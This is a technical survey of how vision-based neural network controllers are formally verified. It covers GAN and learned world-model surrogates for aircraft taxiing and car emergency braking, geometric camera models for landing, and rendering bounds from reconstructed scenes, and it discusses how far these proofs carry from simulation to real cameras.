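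Once every cell has its list of successors, a program can find the safe states. It first marks every cell that lies more than 10 m from the centreline and is therefore off the runway. It then marks every cell that has a marked successor, and repeats this step until there are no more cells to mark. An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell cannot leave the runway, however the latents change from one second to the next. A marked cell may also be safe, since the rectangles contain states that the aircraft never reaches, but the method cannot prove it.

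To find out where the aircraft ends up, the program starts with a set of cells and repeatedly replaces it with the set of all their successors until the set stops changing. Katz and colleagues used this method to prove that an aircraft starting anywhere in a large region of states stays on the runway, and that it converges to a small region around the centreline within 16 seconds. When Cai and colleagues re-ran the method, updating the steering once a second and the motion every 0.05 seconds, convergence took 22 seconds.

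Cai and colleagues also made the calculation overestimate less. A rectangle pairs the largest heading error in a cell with the largest steering angle, even if the two never occur together. They reduced the final set from 661 cells to 240 by tracking which steering angles occur with which states and by analysing two seconds at once. The two-second analysis took 3,955 hours of computing time, compared with 51 hours for their one-second version.

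This describes the aircraft's behavior with generated images more accurately, but it does not make those images more like the ones from a camera. Cai and colleagues state that safety with the generator does not guarantee safety in the real world. Tighter bounds may even remove some accidental protection, because the loose ones covered steering angles that a real image might cause but no generated image does.

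### Changes in appearance that noise checks miss

Many earlier proofs about image networks concerned noise. They showed that the network's output changes very little as long as no pixel in a given photograph changes by more than some small amount. Such a proof covers many faintly speckled images that no camera would ever take, and leaves out most of the images that matter. If the aircraft moves a metre sideways, the white lines fall on different pixels, and a few pixels change by far more than the proof allows. These proofs also cover only single images, not the closed loop.

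The generator fills in the views between the photographs. The verifier checks every position and heading in the grid with every value of the latents, in any order, so the proof covers changes in appearance that are large in pixels but ordinary on a runway.

An experiment by Julian and colleagues suggests that such changes matter for this controller. They searched for sequences of small image disturbances that would steer the aircraft off the taxiway, and found that the network was easiest to mislead while the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two dashes. When they tried the same strategy from other starting points, only the runs that crossed in a gap reached the edge. A noise check on a few photographs could easily miss the gaps. A generator that has learned the 200 m stretch properly will include them in its images, so the proof has to cover them.

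The guarantees therefore depend on what the generator has learned. Katz, Corso and colleagues acknowledge this in the abstract of the journal version, *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2022), where they describe the guarantees as "with respect to the set of input images modeled by the generator network".

### From generated images to a real runway

To get from that set of images to a real aircraft, one has to make several separate claims:

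- The generator covers the images that X-Plane produces on the sampled stretch.
- The sampled stretch is representative of other runways, other light and other weather.
- X-Plane's images match those of a real camera.
- The two equations of motion describe a real aircraft.

The abstract guarantee needs all of them to carry over, and each calls for different evidence.

The equations are probably the smallest problem. They assume a constant speed and a steering angle that takes effect at once, and they have no term for wind or tyre slip. In Julian and colleagues' simulations, the controller issued rudder commands to an aircraft with much more complicated physics. But at 5 m/s an engineer can record a real aircraft's path with a satellite receiver, measure how far the equations are off, and enlarge every rectangle by that amount. The proof might then cover fewer starting states, but the model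 would be conservative about the motion.

The step from simulator to camera is harder to judge. Julian and colleagues suggested using a real aircraft on a taxiway to validate X-Plane, but left this for future work. The coarse images help, because reducing 256 pixels to one removes many differences in texture, but other differences survive. Keeping the brightest pixels in each box preserves thin white lines, and it would also preserve sunlight glinting off a puddle. Julian and colleagues point out that real taxiways have puddles, skid marks and spots of paint.

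Tests of Boeing's TaxiNet provide evidence about other places and weather. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) tested it in X-Plane between 6 am and 6 pm, in six kinds of cloud, with and without rain, from starting points along 2,000 m of runway. The aircraft started up to 8 m from the centreline. It was supposed to come within 1.5 m of the line in 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of a 30-second run. It did so in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs, and it left the runway in 9.1%.

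Fremont and colleagues then looked for the causes. The network did badly in dim early-morning light. On clear afternoons, the aircraft's own shadow moved across the image and made the estimates less accurate, a problem that disappeared when the team turned shadows off in the simulator. The aircraft veered off completely about 1,450 m along the runway, where another runway crosses it and interrupts its markings. When the team gave the controller the true position and heading in the failed runs, it met the requirement every time, so all the failures came from the network's estimates. Training on more varied images raised the success rate to over 80%, but the crossing remained a problem until the team added more images of it.

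These percentages do not apply to the controller that Katz and colleagues verified, because TaxiNet is a much larger network and Boeing deliberately did not tell the testers which images it was trained on. But the same range of things can disrupt both networks. If the 200 m stretch does not include a crossing, nothing in the training data would lead the generator to produce one. The proof then holds only for a runway without crossings, and the calculation does not reveal this limit.

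### The cut in the latent range

The remaining claim, that the generator covers the images from the sampled stretch, depends partly on the range allowed for each latent. The authors first let each latent vary from −1 to 1, but cut this to ±0.8 after the first verification results led them to notice artefacts in some of the generated images. With two latents, the cut removes 36% of the original latent area.

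The cut had a good reason, since an image that no camera could take may cause a steering angle that no real aircraft would receive, and the proof then fails over an impossible case. But, as with reachset conformance, extra images do much less harm to a safety proof than missing ones.

In *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019) examined similar cuts in generators of faces and other photographs. They distinguished precision, the share of generated images that look realistic, from recall, the share of real images that the generator could produce. Narrowing the variation raised precision and lowered recall. With no variation left, precision was high and recall was zero. The cut to the runway generator may have had a similar effect. Katz and colleagues made that cut after seeing verification results, so it is important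 to know whether it removed any realistic images along with the artefacts.

### Measuring what the generator covers

Katz and colleagues chose recall as their measure of the generator, which is the right one of the two for a safety proof. They count a real image as covered if the generator can produce an image within some distance d of it, comparing pixel by pixel:

recall(d) = (real images with a generated image within d) / (all real images)

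A generator is better if its recall rises quickly as the distance d grows. In her thesis defence slides, *Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis*, Katz (2023) compares two versions of the generator by plotting their recall for distances from 0 to 2.5.

The metric is useful for that purpose. It is much weaker evidence that the proof applies to the runway, partly because Katz and colleagues computed it on the training images. A generator that had merely memorised its 10,000 training images would get a perfect score and might still miss the views in between. Low recall on these images would be a bad sign, but one would hope for high recall on them anyway. New images would make a stricter test, and X-Plane can generate as many as needed.

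Using pixel distance is a deeper problem. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) warns that comparing images directly can give a worse generator the higher rating, and Kynkäänniemi and colleagues instead compare features that a trained classifier extracts from the images. A classifier trained on everyday photographs would probably be of little use for 128 grey squares, so pixel distance was a defensible choice here. But the proof is about steering, and two images that are close in pixel distance can lead to quite different steering angles.

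Julian and colleagues' disturbances show this for the kind of network that Katz and colleagues verified. A sequence of 26 disturbed images drove the aircraft off the taxiway, although no pixel changed by more than 0.028. Even if all 128 pixels change by that much, the Euclidean distance between the original and disturbed images is only 0.028 × √128 ≈ 0.32, which is near the low end of the scale in Katz's plot. The direction of the change matters as well as its size. With a limit of 0.035 per pixel, disturbances optimised by a verification tool took the aircraft off the taxiway in 21 steps. When Julian and colleagues instead used the most effective of 5,000 random disturbances at each step, under the same limit, the aircraft stayed within 5 m of the centreline.

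A generator's errors are not chosen to mislead the controller, so they may well be as harmless as the random disturbances. The recall curve cannot show whether they are, because it treats all errors of the same size alike. Katz came to a similar view in later work. The "key insight", according to her slides, is that perception errors do not all have the same effect on the closed loop.

The proof uses the generated images only to bound the steering angle for each cell. A real image could therefore look nothing like them without undermining the proof, as long as the controller's response stays within the bounds for that cell. An engineer could check this more directly by rendering new images at random states, running the controller on each, and counting how often the steering angle falls outside the bounds. The calculation for the braking car's 3,000 test approaches would then apply to the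 images. If the images came from X-Plane, the result would apply only to the simulator, and a result for a real runway would require photographs taken there.

Later researchers have built more faithful surrogates for the same taxiing task, and others have replaced the learned generator with a geometric model of the camera.

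## Emergency braking verified on a learned model with physical parameters

In the runway proof, two random numbers represented everything that could change the image while the aircraft's position and heading stayed the same. Akinwande and colleagues wanted a proof that covered conditions people can name. In September 2026, they built a surrogate whose images vary with the sun's height and used it to verify a car's emergency braking. Their surrogate is a learned world model, a neural network trained to generate what a machine would observe.

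### The braking benchmark

In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) built the braking system in CARLA, a driving simulator. One network estimates the distance to a stopped car from the camera image. A second network turns this estimate and the true speed into a braking force. The second network learned by trial and error to stop 1 to 3 m short of the obstacle.

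Cai and colleagues later turned the system into a verification benchmark. The task is to find the distances (up to 60 m) and speeds (up to 30 m/s) from which the car will stop in time. They divided these states into 100 × 100 cells, each covering 0.6 m and 0.3 m/s, and replaced the camera with a conditional GAN like the runway generator. One version produces greyscale images of 32 × 32 pixels, and a larger version produces colour images of the same size.

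Simulations found crashes in 3,463 cells of the greyscale version. When Cai and colleagues analysed one time step at a time, they could not prove any of the other cells safe, not even the one in which the car is about 60 m away and moving at less than 0.3 m/s. In one step, a twentieth of a second, the car moves at most 1.5 cm, but that may carry it into the next cell. The program then allows for every state in that cell, so the car may be 60 cm closer and moving at 0.3 m/s again. After about a hundred such steps, the car in the calculation reaches the obstacle, although a real car would have stopped within a few centimetres.

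Analysing three steps at once reduced this error, proving 2,669 cells safe and leaving 3,868 undecided. Cai and colleagues also tried a controller that acts 5 times a second instead of 20. The car crashed from slightly more cells, but only 3.5% of all cells remained undecided, because the car moves further between steps and the analysis rounds to whole cells less often. The number of undecided cells is therefore a poor measure of how well the car brakes.

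### Noise latents and physical latents

A GAN's training doesn't tie a latent to a particular condition, so a single latent may change both the brightness of the sky and the texture of the road. If we prove the car safe for all latents between −0.01 and 0.01, we therefore can't tell whether the proof covers driving at dusk.

The braking benchmark restricts each of the generator's four latents to between −0.01 and 0.01. This range is very narrow, because Cai and colleagues list the latents as standard normal random numbers. One such number falls in the range about 0.8% of the time, and all four do so about four times in a billion. The range could be enough only if the latents hardly affected the image, in which case they would represent little of the world's variety. Either way, the proof probably covers little more than one image for each distance. Cai and colleagues mention wider ranges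 and additional latents among the extensions that would need faster verification.

Akinwande and colleagues gave their colour model a single latent, the sun's altitude, from 0° at the horizon to 90° overhead. They collected 13,056 images from 240 simulated drives in one CARLA town, setting the sun at random for each drive, and trained the model to reproduce each image from its state and sun altitude. The model has 28,591 parameters and trains in about 30 seconds. Its design keeps the sun and the distance largely separate:

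image = tanh( (1 + γ₂(z)) · Conv[ (1 + γ₁(z)) · r(s) + β₁(z) ] + β₂(z) )

r(s) is a stack of small pictures that depend only on the state s. Conv combines them into one image, and tanh limits every pixel to a fixed range. The sun's altitude z affects the image only through γ and β, which are straight-line functions of z that rescale and shift whole pictures. The state therefore determines where things are in the image, and z mostly determines how bright they look.

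The set of images that the proof covers at a state s is

g(s, Z) = { g(s, z) : z in Z }

with Z running from 0° to 90°. If the model had a second latent, such as the density of fog, Z would be a rectangle, and with more latents it would be a box with one side for each named condition. The verifier lets z take a new value at every step, so the proof even covers a sun that jumps from the horizon to the zenith in a twentieth of a second. This makes the model conservative about how the light changes over time.

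The model is more limited in the lighting it can represent at any one moment. Multiplying out the formula shows that, before the tanh, each pixel at a given distance is a quadratic function of z. A quadratic can fit gradual brightening much better than the edge of a shadow, which changes a pixel abruptly as it passes over. Fremont and colleagues found in their tests that the aircraft's own shadow disturbed the taxiing network, which suggests that such details can matter.

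### One image per state

Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, share the objection to noise latents but respond differently, by removing the latents altogether. Nobody knows what range to allow for them, and a wide range makes the computed sets of states very large. Their learned world model generates exactly one image for each state.

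They trained the surrogate to match the true images and also to draw nearly the same command from the controller as those images do. The second aim helps with a weakness of the runway generator, whose makers judged it by pixel distance although the proof was about steering. But it also tunes the surrogate to one controller. Akinwande and colleagues fitted their surrogate to the images alone. The controller influenced it only indirectly, by driving the car in the simulated runs, which helped determine the distances and speeds shown in the training images.

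Geng and colleagues tested their model on three standard control exercises, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and on a braking system. From the same starting states, the computed sets of reachable states were 2 to 637 times smaller than with a GAN. One image per state is reasonable for the pole, because the simulator draws the same picture whenever the cart and pole are in the same position. But a road looks different at noon and at dusk, and a model with one image per distance cannot include both. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their model may not handle large changes in lighting.

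One version of the paper also measures the effect of the mismatch between model and camera. It runs the loop from the same starting points with true and generated images and records how far the two paths drift apart. From these records it calculates a margin that a new run should stay within 95% of the time, and widens the final set of states by that amount. For a car climbing a hill, the share of successful cells that it can prove falls only from 96% to 94%. For the pole, the share falls from 85% to 13%, because small errors grow quickly when the machine is balancing something. The "true" images were themselves produced by a simulator. Another version of the paper, which includes the braking system, leaves this step to future work and limits its guarantees to the surrogate.

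### How the procedure decides a cell

Akinwande and colleagues use the same 10,000 cells as the benchmark and try cheap methods before expensive ones.

1. **Search for failures.** A program picks 5,000 random combinations of starting state and latents in each cell and simulates the drive. It repeats any crash with more precise arithmetic. One confirmed crash is enough to mark the whole cell as falsified, even if other states in it are safe.
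2. **Forward bounds.** For each remaining cell, a verifier computes limits on the images, then on the braking command, and then on the next distance and speed. It does this by enclosing every curve and kink in the networks between straight lines, and it adjusts the slopes of the lines to make the limits tighter.
3. **Splitting.** If the limits are too loose, the verifier divides the cell into up to 6 × 6 pieces (12 × 12 for three of the greyscale cells) and tries again. The cell counts as verified only if every piece does.
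4. **Multi-step analysis.** The verifier treats several turns of the loop as one large calculation, as Cai and colleagues did, so that it keeps track of how one step depends on the last.
5. **Backward analysis.** Starting from a collision, the verifier computes which earlier states could lead to it. If the forward set at some moment contains none of them, the car is safe from then on.

One cell covers distances from 30 to 30.6 m and speeds from 15 to 15.3 m/s. Even if the braking command could range from zero to full force, the next distance would be between 29.24 and 29.85 m and the next speed between 14.60 and 15.17 m/s. Limits on the command narrow the range of speeds. The verifier continues until the highest possible speed reaches zero, which proves the cell safe, or the lowest possible distance reaches zero, in which case the verifier needs a finer method. It computes 11.9 seconds ahead,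 just long enough for a car at 30 m/s to stop without braking.

### What the procedure settled

The procedure decided every cell of the greyscale benchmark, using the GAN that Cai and colleagues released. A GPU-hour in the table is one hour of computing on one graphics processor.

| Surrogate and method | GPU-hours | Verified | Falsified | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN, three steps at once | 374 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
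| Greyscale GAN, new procedure | 1,043 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour learned world model, new procedure | 550 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The computing times are only roughly comparable. Akinwande and colleagues note that the earlier team did not specify its hardware, and Cai and colleagues report 374 hours for a controller that acts 10 times a second.

With the benchmark's braking force, roughly 3,300 of the cells contain states from which even immediate full braking would come too late. The controller therefore fails in only a small number of cells where a better one might have succeeded, so the large number of falsified cells does not mean that the controller is bad.

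Backward analysis verified the most greyscale cells, 3,774. Forward bounds verified 2,208, tighter lines and splitting 551, and multi-step analysis only 3, which Akinwande and colleagues cannot yet explain. The 3,868 difficult cells that Cai and colleagues had left open took about 1,030 GPU-hours, while the 2,669 they had already verified took less than 10.

In the colour version, the procedure has not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 unresolved cells. If these cells are as hard as the last greyscale cells, Akinwande and colleagues expect the whole benchmark to take about 3,600 GPU-hours. They could not use the released colour GAN because the verification problem did not fit into GPU memory.

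They also replaced the perception network. The released colour benchmark uses attention, a design in which the network compares different parts of an image, and verifiers have trouble bounding these comparisons. The colour result is for a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image. In a trial of about 10 GPU-hours for each network, they verified 120 cells with the convolutional network and 10 with an attention network of the released size. The convolutional network was easier to verify but less accurate, with an average distance error of 0.38 m against 0.17 m for the attention network.

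The word "verified" needs a further qualification because the verifier computes its bounds with rounded numbers. Akinwande and colleagues do not claim that the proofs hold despite rounding errors in the software library they used.

### How close the surrogates come to the simulator

Reducing the unresolved cells from 3,868 to zero completed the proof about the greyscale GAN but, like the tighter bounds for the taxiing aircraft, did not change the generated images. To measure how closely such images match the simulator's, Akinwande and colleagues compared each surrogate's images with simulator images that they had not used to train their own model.

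The two measures of fidelity were root mean square error (RMSE) and structural similarity (SSIM). RMSE is a typical difference in pixel brightness, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). SSIM compares local patterns and equals 1 for identical images.

| Task | Surrogate | Parameters | RMSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | large GAN | 2.76 million | 0.0414 | 0.855 |
| Taxiing | small GAN distilled from a large one | 232,000 | 0.0407 | 0.849 |
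| Taxiing | learned world model | 50,000 | 0.0368 | 0.867 |
| Taxiing | learned world model | 136,000 | 0.0330 | 0.898 |
| Taxiing | learned world model | 231,000 | 0.0320 | 0.904 |
| Braking, greyscale | GAN | 430,000 | 0.1862 | 0.449 |
| Braking, greyscale | learned world model | 30,000 | 0.1667 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 3.86 million | 0.1908 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | learned world model | 29,000 | 0.1181 | 0.823 |

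The learned world models do better in every row, but the large gap in braking partly reflects how the comparison works. The colour model receives the sun's true altitude for each test image, while the GAN's latents are set to zero. The test images also come from the same simulated town as the learned world model's training images. Cai and colleagues did not publish their training images, so their GANs may have learned from scenes that look different. The taxiing rows are better evidence, because a learned world model with less than a quarter of the small GAN's parameters was still slightly closer, even though the GAN's training images included the test images.

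Even the best braking model does not reproduce images very closely. Its RMSE of 0.118 corresponds to about 30 of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image. This error need not matter if the controller still brakes in the same way. Akinwande and colleagues did check what distance the perception network estimates from the surrogates' images, but they plotted the median and the middle half of the estimates, while a safety proof depends on the worst ones.

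So far, the proof is complete only for the greyscale GAN, which has noise latents and the lowest structural similarity in the table. The colour model with the named condition has an incomplete proof and a substitute perception network. Both models imitate CARLA, and neither has a formal guarantee relating the surrogate to the camera, as Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest training on real camera images as a next step.

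In the simulator, the experimenters chose the sun's height at random, so the model could learn how the sun alone changes the image. This would be harder with photographs from real roads, where a low sun often goes together with winter, wet asphalt and rush-hour traffic. A model trained on such photographs might learn the effects of these conditions as effects of the sun.

### What a named condition adds

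Zou (2026), a safety researcher at the University of York, argues in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that predicting what will happen is different from justifying confidence in a system's safety. Learned world models predict quite well, but they usually leave out the assumptions and operating limits on which a safety case depends, although a physical latent adds one such limit to the model.

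This makes the model-validity claim much easier to test. With noise latents, the claim is that for every real camera image, some setting of four random numbers has the same effect on the controller. An engineer with a test track would not know which conditions to try. With the sun's altitude as the latent, the engineer can park the car at surveyed distances, wait for the sun to move, and check whether the braking command stays within the model's range for each distance. If it does so only when the sun is above 15°, the engineer can rerun the proof for 15° to 90° and tell drivers about the limit. The car can check whether the sun is within that range without relying on the camera, because the date, the time and the car's position determine the sun's altitude.

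But the range covers only the sun's altitude, not its compass direction, so a low sun behind the obstacle and a low sun behind the car count as the same condition. On a clear winter day in Norway, the sun's altitude stays within the range all day, but no latent represents the snow on the road.

In the original experiment, Cai and Koutsoukos trained the perception network with the simulator's rain setting between 0 and 20, on a scale up to 100, and its average error was about half a metre. In one test drive the rain rose above 20 after two seconds, the error grew to almost 11 m, and the car hit the obstacle. The simulated rain changed only the picture, whereas real rain would also have made the road slippery. A proof for every altitude of the sun would not have covered this drive, because it would not have accounted for rain. Rain could become a second latent, but someone would have to think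 of including it, collect images of it and run a longer calculation.

Cai and Koutsoukos tried to catch such cases without listing them. They trained another network to compress and rebuild the training images. It rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, and a run of bad results sets off an alarm. In 200 simulated drives, the alarm went off in all 92 in which the rain exceeded 20, and in at most 2 of the other 108. The alarm took a little under a second on average, and a car at the starting speed of at least 90 km/h travels more than 20 m in that time. They chose the alarm's settings to keep this delay short. For the braking system, they tested the alarm only with rain, so it is unclear how well it would detect snow or a dirty lens.

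## An aircraft landing verified with a geometric camera model

The perception surrogates in the last two sections learned from thousands of images what a camera sees. Santa Cruz and Shoukry, at the University of California, Irvine, objected that researchers had tested such surrogates only on samples. For NNLander-VeriF, they used no images and wrote the sensor function by hand from the geometry of a camera looking at a runway. They could do this because they chose a scene with only two straight lines on flat ground, the left and right edges of a runway 3,000 m long and 40 m wide. A neural network steers the approaching aircraft using the camera's view of these lines.

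### Where a runway corner appears in the image

In a pinhole camera, light from each point in the scene travels in a straight line through a tiny hole and lands on the sensor. Take a point X metres to the right of the camera, Y metres below it and Z metres ahead. If the camera points downwards by an angle θ, the point's position relative to the camera's own axis is

Y′ = Y·cos θ − Z·sin θ

Z′ = Y·sin θ + Z·cos θ

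and the point appears in the image at

column = u₀ + F·X / Z′

row = v₀ + F·Y′ / Z′

Here (u₀, v₀) is the image centre, and F is the focal length in pixels, which is the focal length in metres times the number of pixels per metre of sensor.

Suppose the image is 200 × 200 pixels and F = 250. The aircraft is on the centreline, 50 m up and 1,000 m short of the runway. For the near left corner, X = −20, Y = 50 and Z = 1,000. With the camera level, the corner appears at column 100 − 250 × 20 / 1,000 = 95 and row 100 + 250 × 50 / 1,000 = 112.5. If the nose drops 3°, Y′ becomes −2.4 m and Z′ about 1,001 m, so the corner moves up to row 99.4 and stays at column 95. If the aircraft drifts a metre sideways, the corner moves only a quarter of a pixel.

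### Writing the camera as a neural network

Many verifiers accept only networks built from weighted sums and the function max(x, 0), called a rectified linear unit (ReLU). Such a network can compute only functions made of straight pieces, so it cannot divide by Z′ exactly.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry avoid this problem by describing the aircraft's state differently. They replace its position and pitch (the angle of its nose) with the image coordinates of the two ends of a runway edge, (a, b) and (c, d), and the number ad − bc. They show that converting between the two descriptions loses no information. The division is now in the equations for the aircraft's motion, which a different program handles.

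The camera model then only has to work out which pixels the line from (a, b) to (c, d) passes through. It does this by checking whether the line crosses any of a pixel's four sides. Two line segments cross if the ends of each lie on opposite sides of the other. The sign of a weighted sum of the five numbers shows which side an end is on, and ReLUs can compare signs because

- a and b have the same sign exactly when |a + b| = |a| + |b|, and
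- |x| = max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0).

The whole test takes 68 ReLUs per pixel for each runway edge, or 17,408 for an image of 16 × 16 pixels. This network needs no training because the positions of the pixels determine all its weights. Santa Cruz and Shoukry connected it to the controller, a network with two layers of 128 units trained on example landings. As with the taxiing aircraft, the result is a single network that maps the state to the command.

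### What they proved and what it cost

In the experiment, the aircraft flies at a constant 25 m/s above the centreline, and ten times a second the controller sets how fast the nose rises or falls. The goal is to prove that the aircraft never enters one unsafe region, located 800 m along the runway axis at an altitude of 200 m and a nose angle of 1 radian (57°).

Santa Cruz and Shoukry divided the states into 16³ = 4,096 cubes and calculated how far the command anywhere in a cube could differ from the command at its centre without making the aircraft unsafe. They tried seven margins, from 0.1 to 1.1 radians per second. For each margin, a program searched every possible path through the cubes for 20 steps, which took 2,000 seconds for the smallest margin and 7,000 for the largest. A network verifier then checked that the controller's commands stay within the largest margin. This took an average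 of 76 seconds per cube, so all 4,096 cubes would take about 86 hours. They report times for 100 random cubes and for the first 500, and conclude that the network is safe.

This is a modest property for a landing. Twenty steps cover two seconds, or 50 m of flight, while the plotted sample landing runs for 1,000 steps. The method can also express the requirement that the aircraft eventually reaches the ground with its nose level, but the experiment did not test it. The margin of 1.1 radians (63°) per second is very generous, which suggests that avoiding this one region was not hard.

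Verification would take considerably more computation with a finer image. An image of 32 × 32 pixels needs four times as many ReLUs, and Santa Cruz and Shoukry list the number of pixels among the main limits of their method.

### What the drawing leaves out

Every pixel in the model's image is 0 or 1. An ordinary camera records shades of grey or colour, so a program has to find the runway edges and decide which pixels to set to 1. Most of what the model leaves out could cause that program to make mistakes.

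| Omission | Effect on the image | Could engineers measure it and add it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lens distortion | bends the straight edges | yes, by photographing a grid of known size |
| Blur | spreads an edge over several pixels | yes, as a limit based on focus, exposure time and the aircraft's motion |
| Worn markings | leave gaps in the lines | for one runway, with new inspections as the paint wears |
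| Glare | hides lines or adds bright streaks | partly, since the sun's position is predictable but puddles are not |
| Rain | smears the view and hides distant lines | only as a statistical limit from test flights |
| Other lines and objects | add pixels that the model keeps at 0 | for a surveyed airport, until something moves |

Lens distortion is the easiest to deal with, and it is worth correcting because a one-pixel error at 1,000 m corresponds to 4 m on the ground in the example above. But the correction would complicate the proof, because a curved line is not determined by its two endpoints and a ReLU network can only approximate a curve. Santa Cruz and Shoukry acknowledge this restriction and say their model cannot represent image noise.

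*Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2023), a later paper in the same line of work, adds some of the missing items. It uses camera geometry to design a position estimator with provable limits on its error. Santa Cruz and Shoukry tested the estimator on data from event-based cameras, whose pixels respond to changes in brightness and so pick out edges.

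Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026), in *Perception with Guarantees*, describe the painted markings as polygons and allow for uncertainty in the camera's parameters and the markings' dimensions. They divide all possible camera positions and angles into boxes and compute which pixels the markings could light up for each box. When an image arrives, the method discards the boxes that could not have produced it and narrows down the rest. The remaining boxes are certain to contain the true position, provided that noise has changed no more than a chosen number of pixels. The authors also assume that noise never turns off pixels along the edges of the markings, because event-based cameras detect edges reliably. Worn paint or a patch of snow would violate this assumption even if the camera worked perfectly. Because the paper states the assumption explicitly, an engineer can test it on a badly worn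 runway.

### Scenes reconstructed from photographs

A real airport contains too much to enter by hand as lines and polygons. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois derives the scene's contents from images but still models the camera's projection explicitly. In *Abstract Rendering*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) reconstruct a scene in three dimensions, then compute bounds on every image a camera could take while moving through a continuous range of positions and angles.

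One of their two ways of representing a scene is Gaussian splatting. The scene consists of up to a million soft, partly transparent blobs, each with a position, shape, opacity and colour. To draw a pixel, a program projects the blobs with the pinhole equations and mixes their colours from front to back:

pixel = Σᵢ cᵢ · aᵢ · ∏ⱼ (1 − aⱼ)

where cᵢ is the colour of blob i, aᵢ is how strongly it covers the pixel, and the product runs over all blobs j in front of it. The other representation is a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that gives the colour and density at every point in space.

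If the camera may be anywhere within some range, each aᵢ also has a range. The same aᵢ appears in many terms of the sum, and a verifier that treats each appearance separately gets bounds that are much too wide. In an example with five layers whose coverage can vary by 0.1 either way, these bounds are 0.780 and 1.029, although brightness cannot exceed 1. Ji and colleagues rearrange the formula so that each aᵢ appears only once, and get bounds of 0.826 and 0.926. In 10,000 random trials, the brightness ranged from 0.831 to 0.922. The rearrangement requires a fixed front-to-back order. Where the order of the blobs may change as the camera turns, Ji and colleagues compare them in pairs.

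They passed the resulting sets of images to existing networks that classify an object, detect it or estimate its position. For classification, the camera circled an aircraft at a distance of 40 m, and they divided the camera's path into 62,832 intervals of about 4 mm each. The table gives four of their results with Gaussian splats.

| Task | Correct in sampled images | Proved correct | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
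| Classify an aircraft | 96.0% of intervals | 74.5% | 19 |
| Classify a truck | 71.8% | 31.9% | 16 |
| Detect an aircraft | 81.5% | 51.4% | 7 |
| Estimate position relative to an aircraft, within 20% | 52.4% | 23.3% | 6 |

Some of the gap between the two percentages may come from loose limits, and some from errors that the samples missed.

No controller acts on the network's output in these experiments. Ji and colleagues call the pipeline "open loop" in their slides and leave the certification of controllers to future work. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) covers the closed loop, but only for three standard control exercises with much simpler pictures. Its method splits each picture into objects, moves them geometrically and puts them back together.

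### The lighting on the day of capture

Engineers reconstruct a real place by taking photographs from many known positions and adjusting a model until its images match the photographs. The reconstruction then includes the shapes, textures and clutter of the place without anyone having to list them.

The model also fixes the lighting. *Semantic Radiance Fields as Simulators for Spatial Reasoning in Real-World Scenes* (2026) describes a radiance field as storing a density and an emitted colour. Real asphalt reflects sunlight and emits no visible light of its own, so the stored colour combines the colour of the asphalt with the sunlight on the day of the photographs. If a hangar cast a shadow across the runway that day while the photographs were being taken, the model shows a dark strip of ground there at every hour. Parked aircraft, puddles and worn paint are fixed in the same way. Ji and colleagues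 also give each blob the same colour from all directions, so a wet surface in the splat model cannot glint as the camera passes.

The method accepts ranges of both scenes and camera positions, so one could let every colour vary by, say, 10%. That might cover a thin cloud, but a moving shadow changes some colours by far more, and a range wide enough to include it would probably make the limits too loose to prove anything. The experiments above vary only the camera's position and angle.

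Ji and colleagues state that their analysis is correct only if the reconstructed scene accurately represents reality. Their garden scene comes from real photographs, but their airport scene comes from the Gazebo simulator, according to *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work.

Engineers can check a reconstruction against the real place by putting a real camera in the same position as the model's camera and comparing the images. *Robot-Aligned 3D Gaussian Splatting for Precise Reaching with Wrist-Camera VLA Policies* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.843 between real and rendered frames for a camera on a robot's wrist. The remaining differences came from lighting and reconstruction errors. Like the average errors of the braking surrogates, this average does not show how bad the worst frames are.

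### What an engineer can check by reading

Projection geometry is about as well confirmed as any physical theory, and surveyors rely on it every day. An engineer can check it for a particular camera with only a few measurements, because the same formula applies at every distance. If it is right at 100 m and at 1,000 m, there is good reason to trust it at 500 m. There is much less reason to trust a learned surrogate on views that were not in its training data.

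The claim that the scene contains only two lines has no such support, and taken literally it is false at every airport. Safety depends on a weaker claim, that nothing else in view changes the controller's command enough to matter, and test flights at one airport provide little evidence of this at another. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* says that detailed models of landing cameras have limited expressiveness and do not generalise to real systems. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, criticise explicit sensor models on similar grounds, but they also consider it an open question whether learned models are valid.

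The published equations of NNLander-VeriF seem to contain an error, even though the geometry behind them is well confirmed. They rotate the runway about its own starting point and then add the aircraft's position, but a camera's view rotates about the camera. As a result, the near corners of the runway in the experiment stay at the same place in the image however far the nose drops, whereas in the example above a drop of 3° moved the corner by 13 rows. Reading the position as relative to the tilted camera would resolve this, but it would conflict with the equations of motion, which treat the position as altitude and distance along the ground. The pixel test has a smaller problem. A distant runway edge that fits entirely inside one pixel crosses none of the pixel's sides, so the network leaves the pixel at 0 where the pinhole equations would set it to 1.

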